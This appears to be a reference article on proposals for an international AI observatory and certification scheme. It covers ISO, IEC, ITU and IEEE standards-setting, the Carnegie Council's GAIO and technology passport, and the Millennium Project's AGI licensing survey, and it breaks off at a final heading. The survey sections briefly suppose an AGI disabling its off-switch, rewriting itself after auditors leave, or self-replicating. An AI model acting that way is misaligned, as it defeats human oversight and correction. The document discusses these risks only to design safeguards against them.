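# Proposals for an international AI observatory that certifies AI systems

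## Standards, certificates and observatories

An international AI observatory is a proposed institution that would gather, check and publish facts about what artificial intelligence (AI) researchers are building, which systems people use, and what has gone wrong with them. Most of its advocates also want a body or system that would test high-risk AI systems and certify those that meet agreed standards. The best-known plans come from the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, a nonprofit in New York, and the Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers. The Carnegie Council's *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023), a concept note developed with the engineers' association IEEE, proposes a Global AI Observatory (GAIO) and, as a separate component, a certification "toolbox". *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, by Mulgan,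 Malone and colleagues (2023), presents the observatory as a step that the world could agree on before any more serious regulation. The Millennium Project concentrates on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can match or surpass human intelligence across a broad range of tasks. In *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, its chief executive, Jerome Glenn (2025), wants the UN General Assembly to agree to an AGI observatory, a certification system, a framework convention and a feasibility study for a UN agency. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, would certify countries' regulation of AI instead of the systems themselves.

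### From the standard to the certificate

These plans take their terms from the long-established field of standards and certification, where the words have narrower meanings than in everyday use. A standard is an agreed written specification of what a product, process or organisation should do. For example, a firm that makes water pumps might want a certificate to ISO 9001, the best-known standard for quality management, which was written by a committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 9001 lists requirements for how any organisation controls its work, such as keeping records, checking suppliers and correcting faults, and includes none specific to pumps. The firm can buy a copy and follow it without telling anyone.

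Some standards do not lead to certificates. ISO 26000, on social responsibility, offers guidance instead of requirements, so an auditor has nothing to check compliance against. In 2010 the association of accreditation bodies resolved that its members would not support certification to ISO 26000, and called any such certificate "a misuse of the standard"; ANSI's *It's crystal clear. No certification to ISO 26000 guidance standard* (2010) reproduces the resolution. A list of AI principles likewise cannot be used for certification until somebody turns it into requirements that an outsider can check.

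If the pump-maker wants something to show its customers, it needs a conformity assessment, which the field's standard vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". Testing, inspection and audit all count. If the firm checks itself, the result is a first-party declaration, even if it brings in an outside consultant whom it controls. If a customer does the checking, the assessment is second-party. Certification is a written statement that the requirements are met, made by a third party that is independent of the supplier and has no interest as a user.

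The certifier's auditors first read the pump-maker's documents and then visit the plant, where they interview staff and sample records. Someone at the certifier who took no part in the audit decides whether to issue the certificate. It normally lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year, and the certifier can suspend or withdraw it if the firm stops meeting the requirements. This is a management-system certificate, which covers how the firm runs its processes, so a certified firm can still produce a batch of leaky pumps. For a product certificate, a laboratory would have to test a particular model of pump against a standard for pumps. Even that would give buyers less assurance than many of them suppose, because ISO/IEC caution that a statement of conformity does not by itself carry a contractual or legal guarantee.

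The national accreditation body of the country in which a certifier issues certificates usually checks that certifier, according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. The Global Accreditation Cooperation sits above the national bodies, and ISO explains that it has taken over the roles of two older associations, one for certifiers and one for laboratories. Countries can also agree to recognise the results of each other's testing, certification or accreditation, so that a Brazilian exporter, for example, need not repeat every test in Germany. ISO's *Conformity assessment* describes these mutual recognition arrangements as a way to build confidence across borders.

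Certifiers do not have to be accredited, however, and ISO does not treat an unaccredited certifier as necessarily disreputable. Customers who want to know whether a certificate is accredited have to check. ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* notes that the accreditation association's public database includes only accredited certificates.

Certification also requires someone to own the scheme, which is the set of rules that fix what the certifier assesses, against which requirements and by what method. The owner can be a government, a trade association or a certifier. This role is easy to overlook because it is already filled in established industries. Without a scheme owner, each certifier could apply a standard for AI systems differently.

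A licence, unlike all of these, is permission from a public authority, without which an activity is unlawful. A pharmacy that loses its licence has to close, whereas the pump-maker that loses its ISO 9001 certificate might lose customers but can go on selling pumps. Some certificates are licences in practice. An airliner's "type certificate" is one, since no airline may lawfully carry passengers in a design that lacks it. Writers on AI also use "certificate" in both senses, so the meaning of a proposed certificate depends on what happens to a company that does not have it. Glenn distinguishes the two, asking for certification at the international level and licensing systems at the national level.

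### Who writes the standards

ISO is one of four organisations that recur in the proposals. Its members are national standards bodies, one per country, which are government departments in some countries and private associations in others. Companies take part through these bodies and have no vote of their own. A new standard starts as a proposal to a committee. A majority of the committee's participating members must approve it, and at least five of them must nominate experts. The experts, who act in their own right and not as national delegates, write drafts until they agree. After the committee has commented, every ISO member has three months to vote on the draft. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. A final two-month vote follows, with the same thresholds. The three ballots alone take eight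 months, and the whole process usually takes about three years, which is longer than most AI models stay on sale.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sets international standards for electrical and electronic technology, while ISO covers nearly every other field. The IEC's members are national committees, and it shares its drafting rules with ISO. According to the IEC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its reach extends to 167 countries and 23,333 experts. Because AI concerns both organisations, they run a joint committee on it, SC 42, which has produced a standard for managing AI within an organisation and another for the certifiers who audit against that standard.

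The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency whose members are states, though companies and universities can join its standards work in lesser roles. It calls its standards Recommendations. Fishman (2014), in *Annex to Guidelines on the Establishment of a National Standardization Secretariat*, describes two ways of approving them. In the alternative process, a study group consents to a draft, the secretariat opens a four-week last call for comments, and the draft is approved if nobody comments. Comments can lead to a further three-week review and, if objections persist, to a decision at the study group's next meeting. ITU (2024) left this process unchanged when it revised the rules. The process is quick but open only to drafts without policy or regulatory implications. Other drafts go through the traditional process, in which the ITU first asks its member states whether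 the study group may consider approval. A Recommendation on when an AI system is safe enough to release would surely go through the traditional process.

The IEEE Standards Association differs from the other bodies in that its members are individuals and organisations, not countries. Fees run from US $68 for an individual who already belongs to IEEE to US $16,000 for a corporation with more than US $500 million in revenue. Government agencies join on the same terms as universities, for US $4,200. Those who have expressed an interest in a draft vote on it, even if they had no part in writing it, and it needs at least 75% approval. The drafters must consider every negative vote that comes with a comment, even after the draft has reached 75% (IEEE, 2023). The Standards Board gives final approval. A large AI developer can therefore vote at IEEE in its own name, while at ISO it must first persuade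 a national body.

Nobody has to use any of these documents unless a law or a contract requires it. UNCTAD's *Technical Barriers to Trade*, a course text from the UN's trade and development body, distinguishes between mandatory product regulations, voluntary standards, and the procedures for checking conformity with either. A legislature can make a voluntary standard mandatory by writing it into a regulation, and a big customer can require it in a purchase order. The world trade agreement on technical barriers also "strongly encourages" governments to base their measures on international standards, according to the summary in *Technical barriers to trade*.

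Companies follow some voluntary standards with little need for legal enforcement. The ITU describes its Recommendations as non-binding but generally complied with, partly because they guarantee that networks can connect. A telephone company that ignores them cuts its customers off from those of other companies. AI safety standards seem to lack a similar incentive, because a developer can ignore a standard for testing dangerous capabilities without being cut off in this way, and may gain a few months on its rivals.

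### What "modelled on ISO" could mean

ISO writes standards but "does not perform certification or issue certificates", and it forbids the use of its logo in connection with certification. IEC administers four conformity assessment systems with common rules, but the members of each system do the certifying. The system for electrical equipment includes 95 national certification bodies and 605 testing laboratories, which issued 134,387 certificates in 2025. The IEEE Standards Association writes standards and also runs its own certification programmes, including CertifAIEd, which covers the ethics of AI systems.

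A world body for AI "modelled on ISO", or "building on ISO and IEEE", could be any of three different institutions. If it followed ISO strictly, it would write requirements and leave the examination of AI systems to commercial certifiers, who compete for business from the firms they examine. If it followed IEC, it would run a common scheme in which national certifiers accept one another's test results, and it would need a way to deal with a lenient member. If it followed IEEE, it would both write the criteria and be responsible for the certificates, and it would handle complaints about both. A proposal that cites ISO as the model for a body that issues certificates gives that body a function ISO does not have.

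### What an observatory does

A certifier judges one product or organisation, while an observatory describes a whole field and usually leaves such judgements to others. The two existing bodies that usually serve as models do rather different jobs.

Two UN bodies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. It does no research of its own. Several hundred scientists nominated by governments and observer organisations read the published literature and report every five to seven years on what is known and how confidently. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Line-by-line approval is slow, but it makes the findings awkward for governments to dispute afterwards. The Carnegie Council compares its proposed observatory to the IPCC as a source of "data, models, and interpretation" on which policy could be based.

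The AI Policy Observatory of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is closer to a running catalogue. Since 2020 it has collected national AI strategies and laws, statistics on investment and research, and, more recently, incidents reported by journalists. It is more up to date than an IPCC report but resolves fewer questions. The Carnegie Council criticizes such observatories because they do not represent all countries, provide no oversight and lack depth in their analysis. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024) is more favourable and recommends enlarging the existing AI observatories, chiefly to spread good practice. It treats scientific assessment by independent experts as a separate function, valuable for its legitimacy and for bringing countries to agree on what to do.

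The UN now has an expert body for that second function, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, told a Security Council meeting in September 2026 that the world still needs a common definition of an AI incident and a shared mechanism for reporting one, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Without a common definition, two observatories could count the same year's incidents differently and publish totals that can't be compared.

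Both models also lack a power to request evidence from companies, which matters more for AI than for climate. The IPCC works from published science, and the OECD works from government submissions and newspaper reports. Anyone with the instruments can measure carbon dioxide, but much of the important evidence about frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, is held by the companies that train them.

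### Monitoring, testing, certifying, enforcing

Together, the proposals call for four tasks, and no single body performs all of them in the pump industry. One is monitoring, which means tracking research, systems in use and incidents. Some of the information this requires will come only from reluctant companies.

Testing requires access to the system. In AI, a test of what a system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do is usually called an evaluation. At the same Security Council meeting, Xinhua reported, Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Pump testers agreed on comparable standards long ago.

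A certifier uses test results to decide whether an AI system passes. It needs a threshold agreed on beforehand and enough independence to deny certification to a client. The Carnegie Council's proposal would therefore bar companies that develop AI systems from performing the assessments.

The ordinary chain helps least with enforcement. A certifier's heaviest sanction is to withdraw its certificate, and anything beyond that is up to courts and regulators. The Carnegie Council asks for a body with "limited enforcement powers", separate from the observatory. On 21 September 2026, leaders of more than 20 countries urged binding safety measures for advanced AI, as The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported. Pajhwok Afghan News' *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (2026) adds that the signatories want to explore an international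 body that would both set and enforce standards. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination advises care in borrowing from precedents in aviation, shipping and nuclear energy, because AI systems are much more decentralised. A trained model is harder for an inspector to find than an airliner or a reactor, because it is a file that its owner can copy to another country in an afternoon.

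## The Carnegie Council proposals

The Carnegie Council published its framework on 5 July 2023, a paper on the proposed observatory (GAIO) on 6 July, and a short commentary on 7 July. The framework grew out of two workshops that the Council and IEEE's standards association organised in June. Two UN agencies hosted them, UNESCO in Paris and the ITU in Geneva. The 24 participants included Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the ITU. The Council notes that taking part did not imply endorsing the framework, so the agencies' involvement does not make it a UN plan.

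### The five components

The framework begins with a neutral technical organisation that would review existing laws, best practices and standards to identify the most widely accepted ones worldwide, and repeat the review as the technology changed. It would not write standards, so it would not compete with ISO or IEEE. But wide acceptance is a doubtful measure of quality, since a standard may be popular because it is easy to meet. On some questions, such as when a frontier model is too dangerous to release, the organisation might find no widely accepted standard.

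The observatory comes next. GAIO would issue standardised reports on the features and functions of AI systems in use, updated as close to real time as possible. It would convene experts and publish an annual report, with scenarios for technologies likely to reach the market within two to three years. It would also maintain four registries:

- adverse incidents;
- new and, where possible, anticipated applications of AI;
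- the history of individual systems, including how they were tested, verified and updated, and what happened in countries that deployed them;
- the provenance of data, code and models.

The Council expects the first two to help regulators deal with potential harms before a system is deployed. The histories are mainly for countries that cannot afford to evaluate systems themselves. A health ministry considering buying software to read chest X-rays, for example, could look up who had tested it, what the developer had changed since, and how it had worked in other countries' hospitals. The framework does not explain why a developer would supply this information.

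GAIO's reports are meant to "enable assessment" of whether systems comply with agreed standards, so the observatory would provide evidence about compliance and somebody else would issue the certificates. The Council does not defend this separation, but a good reason for it is that an observatory that certified systems would later have to publish incidents involving systems it had approved, and would have a motive to play them down.

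The Council wants a "normative governance capability" with limited enforcement powers to promote compliance with global standards. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's human rights office could develop it, with technical support from IEEE and similar organisations. The Council doesn't list the powers or say what sanctions the body could impose. It suggests that the body might create a "technology passport", which would make it easier for one country to use assessments made in another.

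Certification belongs to the fourth component, a "conformity assessment and process certification toolbox". The word "process" suggests something closer to ISO 9001 certification, which covers how a company works, than to a laboratory test of its product. The ban on assessments by AI developers also applies to companies that develop the assessment tools. This is unusually strict, because a firm that writes testing software could not use it to assess a client. The rule would also disqualify some of the people who know most about testing AI, and the Council does not say who would do the work instead.

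The last component, which the Council calls "regulation in a box", is a set of software or hardware tools for auditing AI systems and checking that they work as claimed. The tools would be free to everyone, and scientists and engineers would continually check them for errors. The Council considers companies' help essential in building the tools and advising on what is technically feasible, and it welcomes their suggestions about norms. But companies would have no final role in setting the norms, enforcing them or deciding who gets the tools. That rule fits awkwardly with the choice of IEEE as a partner, since companies can vote on IEEE's standards.

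### Facts before prescription

The framework and the GAIO paper appeared a day apart but describe somewhat different observatories. The GAIO paper, by Mulgan and colleagues, proposes six activities, which do not include certification. Like the framework, it calls for an incident database, a registry of AI systems and an annual report. Its registry would be more selective, concentrating on the applications with the largest social and economic effects, judged by how many people they affect, how many hours people spend with them and how much is at stake. In place of the framework's registry of provenance, it proposes a shared body of data on spending, uses and the geography of AI, and working groups on AI's effects in areas such as jobs, education, media and health care. The sixth activity is to offer governments policy options and model laws.

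On design, Mulgan and colleagues mainly argue that GAIO should provide only facts and analysis and leave prescription to governments. They think this could give it legitimacy comparable to that of the IPCC. Its members would include governments, scientific bodies and universities, which would nominate contributors, as happens at the IPCC, with as much transparency as possible about conflicts of interest. However, GAIO would have to work much faster than the IPCC and quickly assess new developments.

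Two of its proposed tasks go beyond facts. Drafting a model law is a form of prescription, even if governments are free to ignore the draft. The paper also says that GAIO would "ideally" set rules for giving outsiders access to AI models, which companies are unlikely to regard as mere analysis. *The world needs a global AI observatory*, a shorter version by Mulgan, Malone and colleagues for MIT's business school, reduces the six activities to four and omits both ideas, along with the shared data on spending. This version is more consistent with the principle of sticking to facts, but it gives up the access to models that the observatory would need to establish many of those facts.

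Access matters because, according to the GAIO paper, companies deliberately keep much of the most important work secret. The paper suggests that GAIO could collect observations from thousands of scientists and citizens, and encourage whistleblowers with methods similar to the US government's "generous incentives". Collecting observations would work best for systems already on sale, since outsiders cannot observe a model that a company has not released. US agencies typically pay whistleblowers a share of the money recovered from offenders, but GAIO could not fine anybody, so it would need another source of funds. An employee who broke a confidentiality agreement would also still depend on the courts of their own country for protection.

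GAIO would not test AI systems either. Apollo Research (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, recommends a UN AI Observatory with a more technical job, including leading the development of the "science of evaluations". That body would improve the tests certifiers rely on, while GAIO would mostly record the results of other people's tests.

Mulgan's other writing suggests why he and his colleagues did not make certification central. In an essay for the magazine *Noema*, Mulgan and Siddarth set out eight kinds of harm, eight domains (such as health and finance) and eight types of response (including licensing). Each of the 512 combinations might need a different rule. In Global Brief's *Not so Intelligent About Artificial Intelligence*, Mulgan calls it "quite wrong" to think that generic licensing or safety rules will be enough. He compares AI to the car,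 which governments made safer with speed limits, driving tests, seatbelts and hundreds of other measures. He still wants the observatory as a "minimum step". If he is right that generic rules are not enough, a single certificate of AI safety would be of little use, and an international certifier would need separate schemes for, say, medical diagnosis and credit scoring.

### Starting without a treaty

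The Carnegie Council's commentary of 7 July, *Achieving an International Framework for the Governance of AI* (2023), calls for the observatory immediately but concedes that the enforcement body may take longer. Wendell Wallach and Anja Kaspersen, who direct the Council's programme on AI and equality, wrote the commentary. Their later submission to the UN's technology envoy, the Carnegie Council's *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* (2023), includes the framework, the GAIO paper and two newer papers on what could be done in the meantime.

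One of these is *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, by Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen. Soft law means norms, standards and commitments that guide conduct without being legally binding. The paper uses the term broadly to include laboratory procedures, conditions insurers attach to their policies, and ethical requirements for publishing research. It argues that, of the five components, only the enforcement body requires an international treaty.

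Wallach and colleagues think GAIO would benefit from a treaty, or at least a resolution, but could begin without either. The July framework had already suggested that an existing neutral organisation could manage the observatory and share the work with other nonprofit technical bodies. The observatory could start with the six activities in the GAIO paper, and states could build on it if they later agreed on a treaty. Wallach and colleagues cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which had no binding force when the UN adopted it, as an example of soft law that came before treaties.

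Founding the observatory on soft law is the most practical part of the Council's proposals, and it is plausible for work that relies on public information. Compiling newspaper reports of AI incidents or comparing national laws does not require a treaty. The proposal is less convincing for information that companies keep private, because the observatory could only ask for it. Insurers might help by refusing to cover hospitals that use uncertified diagnostic software, which would give developers a commercial reason to open their records to an assessor. The paper mentions insurance only as an example of soft law and does not develop this idea.

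The paper gives certification a wider scope than the July framework did. The framework referred to certifying processes, whereas Wallach and colleagues want to certify AI systems that meet defined criteria, which would tell users that a system "has been rigorously tested and deemed fit for its intended application". They would turn best practices into requirements for both organisations and systems. They also admit that the benchmarks for doing this are unreliable and incomplete, and that most existing certification programmes do not publish their criteria. An international body could still tell governments which systems had been tested and certified, and what trade-offs other countries had faced in using them. The paper treats certification as one form of monitoring, alongside tracking the computing power and other resources that AI systems use.

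The second of the newer papers, Kaspersen's *“Middleware” and Modalities for the International Governance of AI* (Carnegie Council, 2023), proposes interim bodies that would connect existing efforts until governments agree on binding rules, which remain her ultimate aim. She calls these bodies middleware, after the software that lets different computer systems work together. She lists 17 measures, in no order of importance, and does not expect one organisation to carry out all of them. An "AI impact hub" would monitor high-impact systems, another body might run the incident database, and rosters of independent experts would examine the effects of AI in different sectors. The July proposal was for a single observatory, whereas this one divides the work among several institutions.

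Some of the measures seem to need more authority than an interim body would have. Kaspersen proposes a "declaration portal", modelled on arms control, that would require states and companies to disclose what AI they are developing and deploying. Without a law or treaty behind the portal, declarations could only be voluntary. She acknowledges that some of her proposals might call for concessions on intellectual property and that national security will weigh heavily in how governments treat them. She also wants global certification programmes to build agreed ethical principles into AI processes, preferably with help from professional technical organisations that have run such programmes before. IEEE is one such organisation.

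### The technology passport

Kaspersen also explains the technology passport, which the framework covered in only one sentence. The passport would record an AI system's "stamps", each showing that experts had checked the system against criteria set in advance. The system would receive a stamp at important moments, such as when it takes in new data, connects to other systems, moves to a new purpose or goes out of service.

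Suppose a company sells a model that sorts emergency patients by urgency. A hospital would need a stamp for connecting the model to patient records. If the company then retrained the model on that hospital's cases, it would need another stamp, and so would a children's hospital that wanted to use the model on patients it was not designed for. A regulator abroad could read this history without having to repeat every check. That would be an improvement on a certificate that describes a system only as it was on one day.

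The passport could require too many stamps. Thousands of businesses may connect the same general-purpose model to their own software, and each connection could need an expert review. Unless the experts had a rule for ignoring minor changes, the passport would work only for specialised systems like the one in the hospital. Kaspersen also does not specify who would issue the stamps, whether anyone could cancel them, or what would happen to a system without them. If systems without a stamp were kept off the market, the passport would effectively be a licence.

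The papers are also unclear about when the passport could begin. The framework makes it part of the enforcement body, the one component that Wallach and colleagues say needs a treaty, while Kaspersen lists it among the measures to take before a treaty. Both could be right if the passport began as voluntary and became compulsory later, but none of the papers says so.

### Neutrality and disputes

The Council acknowledges that its framework "begs countless questions", including how the new bodies would remain neutral and trustworthy and who would settle political and technical disagreements. According to a footnote in the soft-law paper, persuading companies and governments to share sensitive information requires an apparatus they trust. The footnote describes this as central to the wider project but "not germane to this paper".

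The hospital example shows why these points should not be left for later. Suppose two patients die after the model ranks them as low priority. The hospital reports an AI incident, but the company replies that nurses entered the wrong data. The observatory has to decide what to publish, and most of the evidence is on the company's computers. If it records the deaths as the model's fault, the company may lose contracts, and its home government may take its side. If it records only that the parties disagree, the registry will not help the next hospital much. Kaspersen says that whoever runs the incident database must be technically able to assess such claims. That would help the observatory reach a sound decision, but the company would still have nowhere to appeal.

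Kaspersen asks whether the International Court of Justice might handle legal disputes, or whether the world needs a separate judicial body for claims of harm with global implications. Only states can be parties to cases before the Court, so neither the hospital nor the company could bring this case there. A new body could accept cases from them, but its founders would have to negotiate its powers, very probably in a treaty. The plan to start without a treaty therefore works only as long as nobody with much to lose disputes what the observatory publishes.

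The papers offer some safeguards for neutrality. The GAIO paper proposes transparency about conflicts of interest, and Kaspersen would update her rosters of experts every two years and have members declare any involvement in AI development. These rules deal with the interests of individuals. None of the papers gives a budget for the observatory or identifies who would fund it, and a body that depended on donations from AI companies would look partial however carefully it chose its experts. Mulgan himself argues in *Designing New Institutions* (2024) that an organisation needs reserves, above all of cash, to survive hard times. He also describes a "supervision problem", the difficulty a head office has in knowing what its branches do in its name.

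That problem would be acute for an observatory spread over many institutions, an arrangement some people support. In *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues call GAIO a promising proposal and suggest a network of offices in different regions. They also want it to identify the thresholds at which AI begins to pose an unacceptable risk. What is acceptable depends on values as well as evidence, so publishing such thresholds would make it harder for an observatory to claim that it reported only facts.

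The comparison with the IPCC has attracted criticism too. *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new bodies, classes GAIO as an institution for building scientific consensus and lists several objections to that model. Almost two decades of international scientific assessments preceded the IPCC, and researchers agree less about some of the risks of AI than climate scientists do about warming. Companies also restrict access to the data researchers would need. The review adds that without decisive evidence, such a body might provoke disagreement among scientists instead of consensus. This objection applies most to the annual report and its forecasts, because an incident registry can be useful even if its readers disagree about where AI is heading.

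### After 2023

The Carnegie Council does not appear to have published a revised framework, and Mulgan and colleagues do not appear to have revised their paper. Wallach and colleagues reported that people confused the observatory with the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, and said they would accept another name. Wallach had proposed similar coordinating bodies under different names since 2015. In 2024 Mulgan still complained that AI had "remarkably few serious designs or options" for new institutions.

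The enforcement component has poor prospects. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), the London think tank Chatham House judges binding, enforceable coordination on many aspects of AI "close to impossible" under present conditions and suggests that a crisis may have to come first.

The assessment part of GAIO has done better. Both critics and supporters have called the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI an "IPCC for AI", according to AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*. The panel's members applied through an open call and serve for three years in a personal capacity, whereas member organisations would nominate GAIO's contributors. No more than two panel members may share a nationality or an affiliation, which limits the influence of any one country or company. The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented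 its preliminary report at a United Nations briefing ahead of the Geneva dialogue on AI governance of 6–7 July 2026. The panel's job resembles that of GAIO's annual report and working groups, but it does not run the registries or take part in certifying AI systems.

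## The Millennium Project proposals and the 2025 report to the UN

The Carnegie Council would start by collecting facts about AI systems that people already use, whereas the Millennium Project would require developers of AGI to obtain a licence. Glenn submitted an undated paper to the UN, *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, which he seems to have written around the end of 2022. It lists seven ways of governing AGI and a weakness of each. One is to audit and license AGI systems using standards from the UN, ISO or IEEE. Glenn expected licensing to affect purchases, which would give the standards some force, but he thought every country would have to ratify an agreement first.

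He also saw no proof that an online system informing buyers about AGI products would be enough to govern the technology, though it might help them choose. The same doubt reasonably applies to any observatory that only publishes facts, including GAIO. He thought a "TransInstitution", a new kind of body in which governments, businesses, academics and campaigning organisations would all take part, could work best but would be the hardest to set up.

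### From 22 questions to a survey

In the first phase of its study, the Millennium Project then submitted 22 questions to 55 experts from the United States, China, the European Union, Russia, Britain and Canada, according to its *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024). Its announcement of the results, *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI*, refers more loosely to "interviews and collected insights". Glenn names Sam Altman, Bill Gates and Elon Musk among the 55 in the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), so some of the answers may have come from public statements. That would matter little, because this phase was meant to collect issues rather than count opinions.

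The second phase was a Real-Time Delphi, which ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. Participants could return to the survey as often as they liked, read other people's comments and revise their own, whereas in an ordinary Delphi study a panel answers a series of questionnaires, each based on the results of the last. Participants rated 41 possible requirements for governing AGI and five models for a global system. For the third phase, the Millennium Project planned to write scenarios from the results.

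The study defined AGI as general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously, and that handles new problems at least as well as people do. Glenn had argued in his earlier paper that annual audits, like those of company accounts, would not work for a system that can edit its own code, because it might rewrite itself the day after the auditors left.

### How the licence would work

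Suppose a company in Brazil wants to sell an AGI system that manages electricity grids. An independent auditor would first check the system's training material for biases. The company would have to prove that the system was safe and aligned with agreed principles and standards, such as those of UNESCO, the OECD, ISO and IEEE. It would also have to show how it prevented deepfakes and disinformation. A Brazilian agency would check the company's security and staff vetting, and then issue a licence. A new UN AGI Agency would certify Brazil's licensing procedure.

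After the system was licensed, software embedded in it would audit it constantly and report to the Brazilian agency, and authorised outsiders would carry out unannounced inspections and tests. The grid operator would keep a log from which investigators could reconstruct a bad decision. The UN agency could inspect the code at random, while protecting the company's intellectual property. Governments and the UN could cut off supplies of chips or electricity to serious repeat offenders.

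The Millennium Project is inconsistent about what the UN would certify. Most of its text refers to national licensing procedures, but it requires proof of safety before "UN certification of a national license". Certifying each licence would require enough experts to review every AGI system in the world. Certifying only the procedures would require far fewer, but a country could keep its certificate after licensing one dangerous system. The Millennium Project does not say whether a licence would still be valid if the UN refused to certify the procedure behind it. Trager and colleagues, who also want to certify states, say much more about what should happen to a state that fails.

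The scheme would also exclude military systems. One panellist asked how a civilian agency could control the spread of AGI among armed forces. Another expected AGI to emerge first from unregulated military research, in which case the first AGI system would not need a licence.

### What the ratings measure

The participants scored each part of this sequence separately, not the sequence as a whole. The Millennium Project reported the share of respondents who gave each part a 9 or 10.

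| Part of the design | Share scoring it 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| Developer proves safety in an initial audit, before UN certification | 57% |
| Proof of alignment with agreed principles and standards, such as those of ISO and IEEE | 50% |
| Audit of training material before licensing | 49% |
| Unannounced inspections and tests by authorised third parties | 47% |
| UN certifies national licensing procedures that include continuous audits | 44% |
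| UN agency has random access to code | 40% |
| National licensing procedures | 39% |
| Independent system like the IPCC monitors compliance with licences | 38% |
| Continuous audits through software embedded in the AGI | 29% |

The 57% for proof of safety excludes anyone who gave it an 8, so the other 43% were not necessarily against it. The report does not break down the lower scores, so readers cannot tell a requirement that most people quite liked from one that sharply divided them.

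The panellists also did not all score the same thing. One gave unannounced inspections and access to code an 8 because they doubted that the UN could carry them out, which is a judgement about feasibility. The same person apparently gave another item a 10 partly because a high score would make discussion of it more likely. The score for national licensing is even harder to interpret because the questionnaire added "trust label" in brackets, which suggests something voluntary.

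Participants supported rules for the AGI itself more strongly than they supported institutions. Three-quarters gave a 9 or 10 to the rule that an AGI must not disable its human-controlled off-switch or prevent human intervention, and 74% did so for the rule that it must identify itself as AI. One participant explained that limits built into the AGI seemed more realistic than the measures in earlier questions. This preference is a problem for the licensing scheme, because someone must still check that the off-switch works.

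The report's summary takes little account of the scores. It recommends embedded audit software, despite its 29% score, and says that the UN agency should learn from the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which only 28% rated at 9 or 10. It omits the IPCC-style monitoring system, which scored higher than both. It does keep the proposal to watch for signs that artificial superintelligence might be emerging and warn governments, which 59% rated at 9 or 10.

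The percentage for each of the five global models is the share of respondents who expected its effectiveness to be high or very high. The TransInstitution came first with 51%. It would work with narrow AI systems, each performing one governance task and reporting back to people. A UN AGI Agency that left some functions to the ITU, the World Trade Organization and the UN Development Programme came second with 47%. Both figures are about a percentage point too high because the Millennium Project added rounded percentages.

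Ninety people rated the TransInstitution highly, 85 the UN agency, and 84 a decentralised AGI that nobody owns, which is close to the opposite of licensing by a central authority. Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* correctly reported that the TransInstitution, a mixed human and AI system, had come top, but a handful of different answers could have changed the order. Glenn had favoured this type of body before the survey, and he took part in the survey himself.

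### Who answered

The Millennium Project has over 70 local groups, called nodes, according to South Asia Foresight's *New Book Addresses Critical Challenges of Governing Artificial General Intelligence*. The nodes and other contacts recruited the participants. Of the 338 people from 65 countries who signed in, 229 answered at least one question. The report also says that 113 gave no answers, although subtracting 229 from 338 leaves 109. Between 179 and 190 people rated each global model. Glenn later described the panel as coming from 47 countries, perhaps because he counted only those who had answered.

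The participants included Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI, as well as two science fiction authors, a retired NASA scientist and many consultants. The Millennium Project wanted this breadth, arguing that governing AGI also requires diplomats, lawyers and ethicists. Of those who stated their gender, 76% were men. Europeans made up 39% of the panel and Africans 3%, though more than a quarter of the UN's member states are African.

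This group produced useful arguments, but its percentages are much less useful because they describe people who knew somebody in a network of futurists and chose to log in. They can't show what AI researchers in general think, let alone whether governments would accept UN certification.

### Objections from the panel

Several participants doubted that developers could meet the initial audit's requirements. One thought proof of safety was essential but considered the word "safety" too vague. This participant suggested starting with red lines for plainly unacceptable behaviour, such as self-replication or advising terrorists on biological weapons, and requiring developers to prove formally that their systems could not cross them. Red lines would give a certifier something definite to test. Formal proof is much harder, because someone would first have to define behaviour such as advising terrorists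 in precise mathematical terms.

Alignment drew stronger criticism. One participant wrote that it was hard to see what would count as proof, since people cannot prove even to each other that their values agree. Another called provable AGI a fantasy and argued that outsiders can judge what a mind does but not what its internal states mean. If so, an inspector could certify that the Brazilian grid system had behaved well in the situations tested, but not that it shared UNESCO's values.

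Other objections were practical. One participant thought it nearly impossible to audit training data, which can run to trillions of tokens (fragments of text). Companies would also resist showing it to anyone. A supporter of random access to code worried that some countries would refuse it, and proposed giving access to national agencies that would report to the UN. Governments would accept that more easily, but the UN would depend on the agencies whose work it was supposed to certify. Someone else asked who would carry out the continuous audits, and which organisation could judge them impartially.

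Some participants accepted certification but thought the UN should not enforce anything. Others believed a certificate could work through the market. One of them liked "the ISO model", in which an international body would certify AI systems, and investors, company boards and governments would require its certificate. ISO does not certify anything itself, but this does not undermine the market argument, which depends on buyers being able to tell a good certificate from a bad one.

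### The report to the former presidents

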